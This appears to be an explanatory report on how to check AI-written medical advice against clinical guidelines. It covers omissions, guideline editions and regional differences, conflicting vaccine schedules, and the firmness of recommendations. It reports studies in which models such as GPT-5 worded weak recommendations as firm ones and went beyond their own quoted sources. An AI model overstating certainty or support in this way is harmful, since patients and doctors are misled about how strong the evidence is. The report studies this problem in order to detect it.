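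### Preferred to what?

The claim "Apixaban is the preferred treatment" compares apixaban with alternatives it does not name. A checker could support it with a source that compares apixaban with warfarin, even though the original patient, who has no mechanical valve, could also take no anticoagulant for now.

Premise 5 therefore needs a list of options, and someone has to decide which options to include. Dejl and colleagues' model extracted 179 treatment entries from four guidelines on brain tumours. The researchers kept nine, leaving out combinations of treatments and any entry that fewer than three of the guidelines mentioned. Any finding that a treatment has no better alternative holds only among those nine.

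Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their system on exam questions that list the possible answers. On 300 questions from US medical licensing exams, the argument template raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%. Still, ruling out bad options did not always leave a single good one. For a question about which drug would prevent headaches in an 18-year-old woman with a tremor, the system rejected valproic acid because of its side effects but did not rule out either propranolol or verapamil. Propranolol is the better choice because it is also a standard treatment for tremor, but none of the system's arguments included that fact.

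### What the answer leaves out

The answer to the man with the mechanical valve fails because of an omission. Decompose-and-verify checks only claims taken from the answer, so it cannot detect that a necessary warning or question is missing. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in VeriFact.

Asking a language model to look for gaps helps little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI-written notes of medical consultations to make pairs that differed by a single error, then tested whether eight designs of AI judge would score the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The paper cites another study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to AI judges.

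They think models miss omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" gives them no text to examine. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, one version of this method caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes, while another caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%.

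Medical advice is harder to check this way than a note, which can be compared with a transcript of what the doctor and patient said. Advice should include whatever the particular patient needs to know. For apixaban, that might include heart valves, kidney function, other medicines, signs of bleeding and the danger of stopping suddenly. Someone with medical knowledge has to list these items and decide which matter most. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18, barely above chance.

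Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, score completeness separately from factual accuracy. An answer gets 2 out of 5 for completeness if it omits one critical item, such as a contraindication, and the omission materially changes the conclusion. They have not yet tested the rubric, which relies on clinicians to specify the critical items for each case.

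## When can a clinical guideline settle whether advice is right?

"You should start apixaban" is an instruction, so no source can show that it is true. But anyone who has the 2023 American guideline can check the related claim that it rates anticoagulation as reasonable for men with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1.

Replacing advice with a statement about what a named guideline recommends avoids the is-ought gap by relying on someone else's judgment. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, describe guidelines as the work of expert panels that gather the evidence, weigh the benefits and harms of each action, and issue recommendations. The panel has already weighed strokes against bleeds for a class of patients, so the checker only has to find the recommendation and check that it applies to the man who asked.

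### Matching advice to a recommendation

The match has six parts, and a mistake in any of them can produce a wrong verdict.

| Part | Question for the checker | Sentence A, for the 67-year-old man |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does the recommendation cover patients like this one? | Yes, it covers men with a score of 1 |
| Action | Does it recommend this particular action? | Partly: it covers anticoagulants in general, and apixaban is one of several |
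| Comparator | What does it prefer the action to? | No anticoagulant; preferring apixaban to warfarin needs a second recommendation |
| Exceptions | Does anything rule this patient out? | Nothing in his record, though a mechanical heart valve would |
| Edition | Is this the current version? | The 2023 edition rates treatment one grade higher than the 2019 edition did |
| Country | Does the guideline apply where he lives? | Yes, if he lives in the United States |

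The guideline supports Sentence A fairly well, although "reasonable" is weaker than "should". Sentence B becomes a claim that the panel judged the benefits to outweigh the bleeding risk for men like him. Sentence D is harder to settle, because a recommendation to offer ablation to some patients doesn't establish that the others can safely wait.

Programmers have tried for decades to put guidelines into a form that computers can apply. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) traces the effort back to systems such as the Arden Syntax and PROforma, which ran decision rules on structured patient data. In newer work, such as Deng, Martin and colleagues' *CPGPrompt* (2026), a language model goes through a guideline's decision tree one condition at a time.

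The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a guideline recommendation. Tan and colleagues collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms. A language model rejected about a fifth of them, mostly as consensus statements or position papers. The researchers then dropped those published before 2015, which left 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines.

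Even a firmly worded sentence in a clinical guideline may not be a recommendation. One sentence extracted from a guideline by NICE, the English guideline body, stated that all patients need long-term rehabilitation after a certain nerve operation. Clinicians who reviewed the extraction rejected the sentence because NICE had printed it under "Committee comments" rather than among its recommendations.

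A checker can also make mistakes when comparing the action in an answer with the one in the guideline. One guideline in the collection recommends tebentafusp, a specific drug for a cancer of the eye. OpenAI's GPT-4o told the patient only that newer therapies "like immunotherapy" might be an option, and the AI judge accepted this because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. The apixaban case carries the opposite risk, because the recommendation covers anticoagulants in general and a careless checker would also pass an answer that named an unsuitable one.

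The substitution needs a named guideline, and language models are poor at recalling guideline names. Tan and colleagues tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. The models recognised the recommendation behind a conversation 71% to 90% of the time, but gave the right guideline title only 4% to 30% of the time. When they had to write the clinician's next reply, they followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 was best at both naming guidelines and following recommendations. Newer models may well do better, but a checker that can retrieve the guideline doesn't need to rely on memory.

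An answer can also match a recommendation by accident. A model that misreads the man's age as 76 might recommend apixaban because that age puts him in a higher-risk group. The drug would also match the recommendation for his real age, so a checker that compared only the final advice would miss the error. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model follows the guideline's whole sequence of decisions. The researchers built 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines and concluded that reliable decision support remains difficult for the 16 models they tested.

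### A test built from BMJ Best Practice

In November 2026, Google researchers published a much more detailed test of guideline matching, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The test used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients. Each article, called a monograph, covers one topic. The editors draw on published guidelines and turn to expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or unclear, so the study's standard is one publisher's synthesis of the guidelines.

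The researchers used 436 monographs, 354 from the US edition and 82 from the international one. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted the treatment section of each monograph into a decision tree. Each branch describes a kind of patient, and each endpoint lists treatments. The format distinguishes between alternative drugs, drugs taken together, and drugs tried only after another has failed. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, for example, an unstable patient receives an electric shock to restore the rhythm. A stable outpatient receives treatment to control the heart rate, an anticoagulant, and help with risk factors. The model also extracted lists of possible diagnoses, tests and complications.

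Automated checks then compared the extracted material with the monograph. They counted any drug, dose or test missing from the monograph as an error, even if it was medically correct. The model used the approved material to write patient descriptions, each with a reference answer. The researchers sampled 3,200 of the 32,621 cases that passed every check, 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Specialists did not review the individual cases.

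Another Gemini model graded each management plan against the reference answer on a four-point scale.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4, adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation or is an appropriate alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
| 3, minor deviation | Not the best choice, but safe | No routine monitoring |
| 2, moderate deviation | An important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | No first-line treatment |
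| 1, major deviation | Risks severe harm | A contraindicated drug or an unsafe dose |

Adherence is the percentage of plans that score 4. The grader still has to use some clinical judgment, because the wording of that score requires it to decide which alternatives are appropriate. Its instructions prohibit overriding the reference answer with outside opinions, but they also include long lists of omissions to forgive.

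The grader gave the same score as a physician to 178 of 200 AI-written plans, or 89%. That figure overstates how well it finds errors. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans, and the physicians had seen an earlier version's score before they confirmed or corrected it. Physicians also gave 158 of the plans a passing score of 4, so a grader that passed every plan would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Of the 42 plans that physicians faulted, the grader passed 13. It caught the only major deviation in the 200 plans, but one case is little evidence of how reliably it detects dangerous advice.

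The study tested seven Gemini models. The table gives adherence for the weakest and the strongest.

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Web search results, with four drafts merged into one | 74.5% | 84.6% |
| Full monographs that it selected itself | 73.2% | 88.9% |
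| Extracts that it selected itself | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The correct monograph in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The correct extract | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Web search barely helped either model on these cases. With the correct extract, the stronger model's failures fell from about 17% of plans to about 4%, so most of its errors came from not having that extract. Major deviations stayed below 1% for every model under every condition, although that figure depends on the grader's ability to spot them, which is largely untested.

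The results suggest that checkers should spend most of their effort finding the right passage. This was harder for diagnosis questions than for treatment questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five monographs from the list of 354 titles, and its selection included the correct one for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. The man with atrial fibrillation already has a diagnosis, so his question is one of the easier ones.

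A full monograph also contains rules for many other patients, and the model sometimes applied one of those. One patient had back pain with foot weakness and a reduced ankle reflex, which called for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when it had only the extract, but usually delayed it when it had the whole monograph, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

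Extracts, by contrast, can leave out information the model needs. In a case about tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, the model had only the extract on tests and missed the antibiotics that the monograph lists under treatment. A checker that reads a single passage could miss an exception in the same way.

Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so some of the 96.2% agreement may reflect tendencies the models share. The study also tested only Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite models, so it doesn't establish how well the largest models would do.

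### Old editions and foreign guidelines

Recommendations change quickly enough to affect a checker. BMJ revised 283 of the US monographs between December 2025 and September 2026, and the researchers found that 140 of those revisions would alter a doctor's decision.

Bergamaschi and colleagues, for example, describe a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Under the old recommendation, he would change his lifestyle and take no drug. Under the new one, he would also start medication, because the cut-off for treatment fell from 10% to 7.5%. Advising him to change only his lifestyle would therefore have matched the guideline before the revision but would contradict it afterwards.

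The researchers wrote 630 cases around changes of this kind. Without help, the models gave the updated advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and the current monograph raised it by 15.0. With the superseded monograph, every model scored well below its unaided result.

They also compared the US and international editions and built 731 pairs of cases in which the two differ. One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. American guidelines recommend a cholesterol-lowering statin for everyone with type 2 diabetes between the ages of 40 and 75. The international edition, following NICE, advises offering one routinely only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. She should therefore start a statin according to the US edition but not the international one.

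On average, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions of these cases than on the international ones. Some answers used British terms, such as NHS pathways and the emergency number 999, but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A British reader could easily mistake that advice for local practice. The correct regional monograph raised international scores by 18.9 points and narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. The wrong region's monograph sharply lowered scores on both versions.

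These models largely follow whatever guideline they receive, and a checker built on a similar model would probably do the same. If it retrieved last year's monograph on blood pressure, it could mark current advice as wrong and cite a genuine source. Each verdict should therefore name the guideline's edition and country so that a reader can notice a mismatch. Even with the correct monograph, the models averaged only 82.4% on the American cases and 77.0% on the international ones.

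### Patients whom no recommendation fits

Some questions fall outside every guideline. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains 92 questions on lung cancer that vary in how far the guideline and related evidence support an answer. GPT-5 scored 0.68 out of 1 when the evidence fully supported a treatment decision. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, it scored 0.45, and the four other models scored below 0.35. Only seven questions had sparse or conflicting evidence, and the models date from 2025. An AI system also wrote the marking criteria from the same incomplete evidence, so part of the drop may come from less reliable criteria. The benchmark excludes cases with no supporting evidence, so it can't show how models behave when there is no guidance.

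In such cases a checker should report that it found no applicable recommendation, instead of marking the advice "unsupported". It should also report when a matching recommendation rests only on expert opinion, as some passages in BMJ Best Practice do.

A guideline can also fail to settle whether advice is right for a patient with several diseases, because panels usually write for one disease at a time. The 354 topics with US monographs in the Google study make 62,481 possible pairs, and no panel could write advice for each. The decision trees do have branches for some common combinations. But if the 67-year-old man also had a cancer that made him bleed easily, he would still match the atrial fibrillation recommendation on age, sex and score, so a checker that stopped there would accept sentence A. It would also have to search the guidance on his cancer and on every other diagnosis and drug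 in his record.

When those searches return conflicting recommendations, a guideline for one disease cannot determine which to follow. Researchers are working on programs to resolve such conflicts, and *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* mentions one from 2026. But many of these conflicts, like the earlier case of aspirin and stomach bleeding, involve priorities as well as medical facts.

A doctor may also depart from a guideline for a good reason. Bergamaschi and colleagues list patients' preferences, limited local resources, and competing conditions, particularly in older people. If the man with atrial fibrillation refuses lifelong medication, regular review without an anticoagulant departs from the recommendation but may still be right for him. A checker can confirm that he refused and that the answer gives his refusal as the reason, but it cannot determine whether the reason is good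 enough. It should therefore return "departs from the guideline, with a stated reason" and leave that judgment to a person. If the answer gives no reason, the checker should ask for one.

Good care can also score low on guideline adherence. Nine primary care physicians working without AI on 200 of the Google cases reached only 50.5% adherence, but just 2% of their plans contained a major deviation. The researchers point out that physicians write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while a model can easily list every test.

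### When guidelines conflict

The American and British recommendations on statins conflict, but a checker can usually choose between them by asking where the patient lives. This doesn't work for childhood vaccines in the United States, where two national bodies have published different advice for the same children.

Early in 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it would cut the number of immunizations it recommends for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The American Academy of Pediatrics approves its own schedule, which it explains to parents in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026). The Academy and other groups sued, and in March a district court issued a preliminary injunction against the federal changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary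 Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026).

The dispute continued on August 10, when President Trump signed an executive order that called for fewer recommended vaccines and for separate shots in place of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (Mosbergen, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, 2026). The Academy objected that the order lacks scientific backing and leaves children vulnerable to preventable diseases (TPR, *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians' opposition*, 2026).

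In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar changes and states were increasingly separating their policies from federal advice. The government appealed against the court's order. At a hearing, appeal judges questioned the part that suspended appointments to the federal vaccine committee, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

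Now suppose an AI system tells a parent, "Your daughter should have this vaccine." The vaccine is on the Academy's schedule and was one of the 17 federal immunizations, but it isn't one of the 11. A useful checker would return something like this:

| Source | Does the advice match? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics schedule, 2026 | Yes | Current |
| Federal schedule with 17 immunizations | Yes | The version before the 2026 changes |
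| Federal list of 11 immunizations | No | A court halted the change in March 2026, and the government appealed |
| The family's state | Depends on the state | Some states no longer follow federal advice |

The overall verdict should be "guidelines conflict". It should include the date of the check because a ruling on appeal could change the table. A score of 0.5 would hide the disagreement, and a majority vote would depend on how many organisations happened to publish a schedule.

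A checker can report a conflict without treating the sources as equally reliable, and can also describe how each body reached its recommendation. For example, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* explains how federal recommendations were made before 2025. A committee of expert volunteers met monthly for one to two years before a vaccine was licensed to examine its safety, its effectiveness and the disease it prevents. A parent can compare that process with the one behind a newer list of recommendations.

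The answer would have been much easier to check if the AI system had written, "The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends this vaccine for your daughter," because that is a factual claim that can be checked against one source. But only marking it "supported" would leave the parent unaware of the dispute, so the checker should also add that federal advice may differ.

### Agreement is not correctness

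Guidelines can be wrong. A panel may misread the evidence or weigh the outcomes in a way the patient would reject. In the blood pressure example, the same advice to the same man passes under one edition and fails under the next. The problem could grow as models improve. If a model's advice reflects new trials that have made a recommendation outdated, a guideline checker will mark that better advice as an error.

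The objection is sound, and it limits what a match can establish, but a guideline is at least a public standard that people can contest. Readers can see which body issued a recommendation and what evidence it cites, and argue that the body made a mistake. Such arguments can have consequences, as the lawsuit over the vaccine schedule shows. An AI grader's opinion gives people much less to argue with, and it may change without notice when the developer updates the model. If a guideline checker gives a bad verdict, someone can trace the fault to the recommendation, the edition or the match, and correct it.

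This reply is weaker for the Google benchmark than for guidelines that anyone can download. BMJ licenses its monographs, so the researchers could not release them or the cases built from them. They published their method and instructions, but outsiders can't check most of the reference answers against the source text.

The objection also means that a checker should call sentence A "consistent with the 2023 American guideline for men with a score of 1" rather than "correct," even if every part of the match succeeds. The checker can defend that narrower claim, which also gives the man and his doctor a specific recommendation to question.

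## Does the advice sound as firm as the guideline behind it?

The 2023 American guideline calls anticoagulation "reasonable" for men with a score of 1, but sentence A tells this man he "should" start apixaban. Both favour treatment, so a checker that compared only the action would pass the sentence. They differ in modal force, which is how firmly the wording presses someone to act. Stating advice more firmly than its source does is called strength inflation. A checker can look for it because guideline panels grade their advice and print the grade or signal it with set phrases.

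### How panels grade their advice

Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has two levels of recommendation strength. Strong recommendations begin "we recommend", and conditional ones, which some panels call weak, begin "we suggest". *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow’s Milk* (Brozek, Firmino and colleagues, 2022) explains what each means for patients. All but a small proportion of fully informed people would want to follow a strong recommendation. Most would also want to follow a conditional one, but many would not, so the doctor has to help each patient reach a decision that fits their values.

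The same milk allergy guideline makes two opposite conditional recommendations based on the same evidence. The panel suggests treatment with small, rising doses of milk for people who most want to be able to consume it, and suggests against the treatment for people who most want to avoid allergic reactions during it. An AI answer that said "You should have this treatment" would follow only the first recommendation, and the patient would not learn that there was a choice to make.

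American cardiologists use a finer scale. The American Heart Association's *Clinical Update*, a slide set on the 2023 atrial fibrillation guideline, lists its classes.

| Class | Strength | Benefit against risk | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | Benefit >>> risk | "is recommended", "should be performed" |
| 2a | Moderate | Benefit >> risk | "is reasonable", "can be useful" |
| 2b | Weak | Benefit ≥ risk | "may be reasonable", "may be considered" |
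| 3: No Benefit | Moderate | Benefit = risk | "is not recommended", "should not be performed" |
| 3: Harm | Strong | Risk > benefit | "potentially harmful", "should not be performed" |

The third column applies directly to sentence B, "The benefits of anticoagulation outweigh the bleeding risk." Anticoagulation for a man with a score of 1 is in class 2a, which means the panel judged that the benefit clearly exceeds the risk for such men as a group.

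NICE uses verbs to show how strong a recommendation is. Its *Writing recommendations* says that guidelines usually use "offer" when the evidence is strong and "consider" when it is less certain. Both verbs are instructions to clinicians, so "offer apixaban" tells the doctor to propose the drug and leaves the patient free to refuse it. The equivalent advice to a patient is "Your doctor should offer you apixaban", which is milder than "You should start apixaban."

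Guidelines are easiest to check when they print the grade after each recommendation. *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* (Gregson, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) does this throughout, so a program can read "strong recommendation" or "conditional recommendation" without inferring the strength from the verb.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels grade their confidence in the estimated effects (certainty) separately from how widely people should follow the advice (strength). According to the American Heart Association's slides, any class of recommendation may go with any level of evidence, and a recommendation can be strong even if it rests on expert opinion. Brozek and colleagues' panel made one strong recommendation on very low certainty evidence. It advised clinicians against treating milk allergy through the skin outside research studies, because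 better studies must come first.

Such combinations are common. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined 45 guidelines written by the GRADE working group or its two co-chairs. The guidelines reported both grades for 864 recommendations.

| Certainty of evidence | Strong | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
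| High or moderate | 80 | 84 |
| Low or very low | 104 | 596 |

More than half of the strong recommendations (104 of 184) rest on low or very low certainty evidence. When the evidence was good (top row), panels made conditional recommendations slightly more often than strong ones, so a checking program can't infer the strength of a recommendation from the quality of the evidence behind it.

GRADE allows a strong recommendation on poor evidence in five situations:

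- The condition is life-threatening and the treatment may help.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established.
- Two options seem equally beneficial on poor evidence, and good evidence shows that one is less harmful.
- Good evidence shows that two options are equally beneficial, and poor evidence suggests that one is more harmful.
- The benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic.

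Gao and colleagues judged that 91 of the 104 fitted one of these. They also examined 88 Chinese guidelines on traditional medicine and found that only 19 of the 504 strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence fitted. So a panel can overstate its own advice, and a checker that compares an answer with the panel's grade will miss the overstatement. Firm wording without direct evidence also occurs in mainstream guidelines. *Flying blind*, a review of advice on monitoring ten common chronic diseases, classed 89 of 103 NICE recommendations as "should" and found no direct evidence for 39 of them.

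An answer can give firm advice while admitting that little is known. For example, "Don't have this skin treatment outside a study, because nobody has tested it well enough" accurately represents the milk allergy panel's position. A checker that treated all firm wording on poor evidence as an error would wrongly reject this answer.

### How people read "must", "should" and "may"

Set phrases work only if readers understand them as the panel intended. To test this, researchers surveyed the 1,332 people registered for a 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They presented recommendations containing 12 different terms and asked how much obligation the guideline's authors meant to convey, on a slider from 0 to 100. The 445 who replied gave "must" a median of 100, with little disagreement. The medians for "may" and "may consider" were 37 and 33. All the other terms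 fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. More than half of the respondents had helped to write guidelines, but only 30% provided health care, so the results reflect the views of people who produce guidelines more than those of practising doctors.

In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries what they would do after reading a recommendation.

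| | Strong recommendation to treat | Weak recommendation to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Would treat all eligible patients | 87.3% | 8.6% |
| Would treat selected patients | 4.9% | 47.2% |
| Would only consider treatment | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| Average number treated per 100 eligible | 88 | 46 |

The respondents largely agreed on strong recommendations but not on weak ones, for which most doctors' estimates ranged from 30 to 80 patients in 100. Some of that spread is appropriate, since a weak recommendation should lead to different choices for different patients. But the gap between 88 and 46 suggests that strength inflation could change how many people receive a treatment, at least if doctors respond to AI answers as they do to guidelines.

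Phrases about evidence are harder to read correctly. Some journal editors reserve "associated with" for studies without random assignment, which provide weaker grounds for claiming that a drug works. Only 48.5% of Griebenow and colleagues' respondents ranked "associated with improved life expectancy" below "causes improved life expectancy". The figure for "could improve" was 87.3%.

### Measuring the gap

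A checker can place the answer's wording and the guideline's grade on the same scale. *More Guidelines than states*, a comparison of American guidance on lead poisoning, sorted every recommendation into "must", "should" or "consider", then merged the first two because "must" was so rare. A slightly finer scale is more useful for AI answers, because they can say "must" when no guideline panel did.

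| Level | Wording in the answer | American class | GRADE | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "must", "have to" | None | None | "must" (rare) |
| 3 | "should", "is recommended" | 1 | Strong | "offer" |
| 2 | "is reasonable" | 2a | Conditional | "consider" |
| 1 | "may be reasonable", "could consider" | 2b | Conditional | "consider" |

Advice against an action gets the same levels with a minus sign. The check then has five steps:

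1. Find the advice in the answer, along with any words elsewhere that soften or harden it.
2. Give the wording a level.
3. Find the matching recommendation and give its printed grade a level.
4. Compare the signs. If they differ, report that the answer advises the opposite of the guideline, and stop.
5. Otherwise, ignore the signs and subtract the guideline's level from the answer's. A positive result means the answer is too firm, and a negative one means it is too weak.

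GRADE's conditional recommendations and NICE's "consider" each cover two levels, so wording at either level counts as a match.

For the 67-year-old man, the American grade for anticoagulation is class 2a, or level 2. The current European guideline, from 2024, also puts anticoagulation in class IIa for patients with a score of 1, according to Medicom's *guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*. He also scores 1 on the European version.

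| Version of sentence A | Level | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must start apixaban today." | 4 | +2 | Two levels too firm |
| "You should start apixaban." | 3 | +1 | One level too firm |
| "It is reasonable to start apixaban." | 2 | 0 | Matches |
| "You could consider apixaban." | 1 | −1 | One level too weak |
| "You should not take an anticoagulant." | −3 | None | Opposite direction |

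The original sentence is right to favor anticoagulation, but it is one level too firm under both guidelines. *Relationships, Current Issues, Safety and Efficacy of Oral Anticoagulation in Cancer Patients* reports that the American guideline put anticoagulation for this score in class 2b before 2023, so the sentence would then have been two levels too firm by that standard.

The levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, and the conference survey found that people's readings of the middle terms overlap. A gap of one level is therefore better reported as a warning than as a failure, though it can still matter. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists 21 quality-of-care measures for atrial fibrillation, all based on class 1 or class 3 recommendations. The recommendation that covers this man is class 2a, so none of the measures can be based on it, and "should"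 implies an obligation that American cardiologists have not written into their own measures.

A corrected answer could tell him that starting an anticoagulant such as apixaban is reasonable, and what to do if he is unsure. The 2023 American guideline itself, *Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar, Chung and colleagues, 2024), advises undecided patients at intermediate risk to consider other factors that affect their stroke risk. The slide set's examples include obesity, poorly controlled blood pressure and reduced kidney function.

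Sentence D, "It is reasonable to defer catheter ablation", advises against the procedure for now, which puts it at −2. Joglar and colleagues' guideline gives ablation a class 1 recommendation as a first treatment for selected patients. If this man is one of them, sentence D advises against what the guideline recommends. If he isn't, that recommendation doesn't apply and there is no gap to measure.

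A checker should also read the printed grade rather than infer it from the verb, because even professionals use the phrases loosely. The American Heart Association's slides list screening for sleep apnoea under class 2b but introduce it with "It is reasonable", which their own key assigns to class 2a. The review of cancer patients uses "should be considered" for a European class IIa recommendation and an American class 2b one in the same sentence. A program that searches for keywords is especially likely to mistake that phrase for a firm recommendation, because it contains "should". "Should not be performed" is also ambiguous, because American panels may use it both for treatments that do harm and for treatments that do no good.

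### GPT-5 and 59 endoscopy recommendations

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested how often a model gets the firmness of its advice wrong. They wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. In December 2025 they gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked for the most appropriate management according to current guidelines. Three experts then marked each response pass or fail, by majority, on whether it followed the guideline and, separately, on whether its wording suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

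| Recommendations | Followed the guideline | Suitably worded |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| 44 strong | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| 15 weak | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| 41 with high- or moderate-quality evidence | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| 18 with low-quality evidence | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

GPT-5 followed 14 of the 15 weak recommendations, so a checker that looked only at content would have passed nearly all of them. The experts approved the wording of only five. The published counts are off by one (38 and 5 make 43, not 44), but even if the five should be six, the result would hardly change.

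Maida and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The number of suitably worded responses rose from 44 to 56. Hedging every answer can't explain the improvement, because 44 of the recommendations were strong and hedged answers would have failed on those. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish most strong recommendations from weak ones, but its wording did not reliably reflect the difference without that instruction.

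The experts agreed closely about wording, with a score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is encouraging for automating the check, but the conditions made agreement easier. The experts had a coding guide and knew the grade of each recommendation while they marked. They needed the grade for the comparison, but they could also use it to predict where overselling was likely. One of the three had helped to write the cases. The study used one model and one response per case, so another run might have given somewhat different counts. Strength and evidence shared a single mark, so readers can't tell which of the two a failed response misrepresented.

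### Fourteen models and their quotations

Zhang and Chen found far less strength inflation in their larger test, in which models had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Their 222 questions came from 74 passages in American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each passage yielded one factual question, one about an invented patient, and one about discussing the matter with a patient. The models received the relevant guideline text. A program checked that each quotation appeared in that text, and an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assessed whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

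The table shows seven of the 14 models. The fourth column adds claims whose missing support the judge later found in the text the model had read.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Supported after a search of the text | Strength inflation, among claims with a genuine quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 18 of 563 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 14 of 527 |
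| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 33 of 612 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 40 of 645 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 29 of 647 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 15 of 195 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 6 of 207 |

Claude Opus 5's low score mostly reflects incomplete quotation rather than invention. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the aspirin, not the starting date. Opus 5 wrote many long sentences, which made such gaps more likely, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on short ones. When Zhang and Chen changed one instruction to ask for a quotation that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%.

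The judge sorted the shortfalls into four types. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation, and 3,145 of those claims went beyond the quotation without contradicting it.

| Type of shortfall | Claims | Share of the 7,049 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim adds something the quotation doesn't mention | 2,725 | 38.7% |
| The claim is firmer or more certain than the quotation | 293 | 4.2% |
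| The claim covers more patients than the quotation | 115 | 1.6% |
| The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.2% |

Extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone is an example of the third type. It can mislead a patient as badly as strength inflation can, and a checker that compares only "should" with "may" would not detect it.

The figure of 293 is less reliable than the support rates. Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with about nine in ten, but they checked only whether the quotation supported the claim, not which type of shortfall applied. Two other AI judges counted 196 and 216 cases of strength inflation among the same claims. They counted fewer cases than the first judge for Opus 5 (22 and 20, compared with 40) but more for Gemini 3.6 Flash (47 and 48, compared with 37). The overall rate stays between about 3% and 4%, but the ranking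 of individual models depends on the judge.

### Why the two rates differ so much

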